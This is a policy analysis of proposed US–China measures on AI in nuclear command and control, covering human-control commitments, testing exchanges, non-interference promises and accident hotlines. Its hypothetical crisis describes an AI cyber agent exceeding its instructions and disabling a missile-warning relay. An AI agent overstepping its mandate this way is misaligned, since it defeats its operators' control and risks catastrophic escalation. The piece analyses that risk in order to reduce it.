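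Each government would have to disclose which functions it reserves for people, and leaving a function off the list would hint that it might use AI there. The other side could check almost none of this. But officers and engineers would at least have a written rule to cite if someone asked them to install software that broke it. The Lima sentence on human control over nuclear use does not clearly give them such a rule.

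A ban on certain weapons would be easier to check. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, possibly covering every autonomous platform that could carry nuclear weapons, so that governments could not evade it by calling a weapon conventional. Jiang would ban nuclear weapons on any uncrewed platform, even one that a person steers remotely. His version is more practical because it is easier to see that a submarine has no crew than to find out who or what is steering it.

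Jiang would start with a promise by China and the United States not to deploy such weapons in the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea or other hotspots. The two countries would then consult others and eventually discuss a treaty. Each side would have to be more open about which of its platforms carry nuclear weapons, and confirming that a particular drone carries none would still be difficult. Russia might refuse to join, since it is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

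### Exchanging information about tests

Kahl proposes that the two countries exchange their testing principles for military AI and documents describing the testing process, but "not code". American engineers could explain that they test warning software against broken sensors and forged data, and say who has to approve the results. They would not share the program, the data or the scores.

Jiang recommends that each government also conduct a fail-safe review, a search of its own nuclear forces for ways an accident, a hacker or an unauthorised person could cause a disaster. The United States has already conducted one. After the reviews, the two sides would share whatever they could discuss openly, such as how they use backup systems and kill switches.

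Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, launched a project in November 2026 to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing, and different political leaders in Washington, might accept. It thinks the role of private companies could help. Because AI began as a commercial technology, its testing standards are already partly public, and governments can refer to them in an agreement more easily than to secret programmes. Each side could promise that its warning software meets a named public standard without disclosing much else. But a test designed for office software may be a poor guide to how warning software will react to an unfamiliar radar signal.

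An exchange could make both countries safer, even though it would not prove that anyone had run the tests. If Chinese engineers learned that the Americans tested for a type of forged data they had not considered themselves, they would have good reason to add the test even if they did not trust the Americans.

### Promising not to interfere

Sisson, Kahl and Jiang each propose a different promise to protect the other side's NC3. Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on it. Kahl wants both countries to promise not to use AI to interfere with it. In his May paper, Jiang suggested that the two countries not attack AI systems within NC3 at all, including by data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from or uses).

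The table applies each promise to an attack on AI-based warning software.

| Act | Sisson | Kahl | Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent attacks the software without an order | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An officer orders an AI agent to attack it | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Human hackers attack it without using AI | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |
| An AI agent copies data but changes nothing | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

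The last row may matter most, because spying is more common than sabotage and can look like preparation for it. Levite and a group of American and Chinese co-authors studied cyber threats to nuclear command in 2021. Su and colleagues report that the group identified dangers to stability including spying, attacks on systems shared by military and civilian users, and attacks by third parties hoping to start a conflict. Jiang says the study's recommendations did not make it into policy, which is a reason not to expect too much from unofficial talks.

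To keep any of these promises, a government has to know which networks to avoid. Jiang acknowledges that nuclear command runs through many scattered sites, some civilian or shared with conventional forces. A map of those sites would be extremely valuable to an attacker if the promise failed. The two sides could instead name just categories, such as ground stations for warning satellites, but an AI agent might not recognise such a station.

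Compliance would be somewhat easier to observe than with a rule about a country's own command centre, because the victim of an intrusion might notice it, even if it struggles to prove who was responsible.

### Reporting accidents

Jiang's September proposals include a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive software could respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other could mistake the response for an attack. In May he also suggested new links that would work after an attack on power or communications, and procedures modelled on international air accident investigations.

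Kahl suggests steps that would help officials communicate precisely on such a line. The two countries would agree on categories of AI failure and a standard procedure for reporting unintended effects. They would notify each other of exercises involving AI, such as those with drone swarms, and share safety lessons afterwards. They would also agree on ways to confirm that a voice or text message was genuine, since AI can now forge both.

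Each side would have to disclose embarrassing accidents quickly. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would even answer the phone, noting that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. According to AsiaOne, she wrote that Chinese officials don't want to communicate until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". One solution would be to let duty officers exchange a few standard messages without permission, but China's leaders would have to give up a little control over what is said.

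### A case with minutes to decide

Suppose an American cyber unit sends an AI agent to map Chinese military networks. The agent exceeds its instructions and shuts down a relay that carries data from China's missile-warning radars. Officers in Beijing lose radar coverage of part of the Pacific. They know an enemy might cut that coverage just before a strike, and they have about twelve minutes to advise their leaders whether to raise the alert level and prepare to launch.

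Under a shared definition of control and a list of barred functions, software in the Chinese command centre could not raise the alert by itself, and an officer would have to look for other evidence. If the warning satellites still worked and showed no launches, he would have a good reason to wait. But he would still not know who had shut down the relay, and the rules would help him little if no other sensor worked.

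Exchanges on testing would help mainly before an incident. With them, American engineers might have discovered that the agent ignored its limits, and Chinese engineers might have built a second relay. Once the radar data disappeared, a document about test procedures would have helped little.

Under a promise not to interfere, the American unit should have programmed its agent to stop and ask a person before disrupting anything that might belong to NC3. That would work only if the agent recognised that the relay might be part of NC3. During the crisis, Chinese officers might conclude from the promise that the disruption was probably a mistake, or that the Americans were about to start a war, because they would not break such a promise for any other reason.

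The working-level talks that CNAS proposed might make the first interpretation more likely. Stokes and Remler ask what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target. Officers who had discussed that question with Americans would at least keep in mind that an attack could be an accident. A ban on uncrewed nuclear weapons would not affect their interpretation.

A hotline could make the most difference, but only if the message was hard to fake. Suppose the officers put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 per cent, and four minutes into the crisis an American officer calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would send this message after 90 per cent of accidents and, as a lie, after 60 per cent of attacks, the officers should lower their estimate only to about 14 per cent.

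Suppose the American also explains how the agent got in and how to shut it out, and the radar data returns two minutes later. An attacker would rarely reveal this. If Washington would do so after 60 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks, the estimated chance of an attack falls to about 2 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the content of a warning matters more than the phone line. To give such a warning, the United States would have to admit to spying and reveal how it had broken in, all within a few minutes.

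### The Cold War comparison

The United States and the Soviet Union, enemies with thousands of nuclear weapons, reduced several nuclear dangers without trusting each other. They signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972 and another on dangerous military activities in 1989. In the 1989 agreement, they promised not to interfere with each other's command and control networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. Kahl and Jiang now propose something close to that promise.

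Su and colleagues also cite cooperation over permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. A government can explain how such a lock works without revealing the code. Exchanges on testing would likewise depend on separating a safety method from the secret it protects.

A more recent example is the voluntary 2014 code on unplanned encounters at sea, which the navies of China, France, Russia and the United States have all joined.

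Naval rules are much easier to check than a commitment to human control. A captain can see whether another ship turns away, and if it doesn't, he can photograph it and complain. The two navies also meet often enough for each to respond in kind to how the other behaves. Nobody on the American side can watch whether a Chinese officer questions a computer's assessment, so a breach might remain hidden until it caused a disaster.

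The comparison is also weak because the Cold War had two main nuclear powers, and Perry World House doubts that the same model will work for three. An agreement that reassured China and the United States might leave Russia free to do what both had given up. Countries with smaller arsenals matter too, and Jiang suggests that China could discuss safeguards with Pakistan while the United States talks to India.

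Perry World House thinks people overstate the problem of AI changing too fast for agreements to keep up, because armed forces take years to adopt a new technology. This argument is more convincing for large systems such as warning networks than for an AI agent that an officer can start using right away.

### Do unverified promises mislead?

One objection is that a promise nobody can check may be worse than none, because it makes people feel safer than they are. Shanahan makes a version of this argument about the Lima agreement. He finds it encouraging but thinks it draws attention away from a harder problem, which is that AI throughout NC3 and the systems around it could give leaders false confidence in their information. Critics also doubt that China would keep its word. CNAS acknowledges that China has a poor record of complying with bilateral agreements, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity,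 and that sceptics expect new ones to constrain the United States more than China.

Stokes and Remler reply that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can press China to behave responsibly without giving up American capabilities. Kahl similarly recommends looking for "no-regrets" measures. A good test is whether a government would still be glad it had made the promise if it learned the other side had cheated.

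Most of the proposals would be worth keeping even if the other side secretly broke them. If the United States kept people in charge of judging missile warnings and China secretly didn't, American officers would still be less likely to start a war by mistake. The same is true of Sisson's rule that only people may order an attack on nuclear command.

Jiang's wider promise fails the test. The United States has worked on ways to disable missiles before launch, including by disrupting the networks that control them. If it gave up that option while China kept its own, it would lose a capability that some American commanders value. Washington might still decide to give it up for the sake of a calmer China, but it would need more confidence in Chinese compliance than anyone can offer now. Jiang admits that his measures fall far short of credible and verifiable assurances, but argues that doing nothing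 would make mutual fear worse.

Shanahan's point is better understood as a reason to make the promise more specific. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that "turn a broad political principle into operational safeguards". A promise that lists what it covers is less likely to mislead people, because they can see what it leaves out.

### Do talks expose secrets?

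Kahl accepts that openness could create real or perceived weaknesses and invite espionage, which might keep one or both countries out of an agreement. Even describing a test can reveal a weakness. If American engineers said they tested their software against one type of forged satellite image, Chinese specialists might infer that the software had once failed to detect such forgeries. China has more reason to worry about these disclosures because its nuclear force is smaller.

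The experts mainly reply that governments can share methods while withholding code, data and results. Governments can also begin with subjects that reveal very little, such as definitions and the format of an accident report. This would protect most secrets but limit what either side learned.

Each step towards real verification makes disclosure riskier. Revealing a list of protected networks would be more dangerous than sharing a definition, and allowing a visit to a command centre would be more dangerous still. For now the two governments could reasonably stop well before that point. They could agree that duty officers are allowed to report an accident at any hour, and that someone in the other capital will answer, without seeing each other's software.
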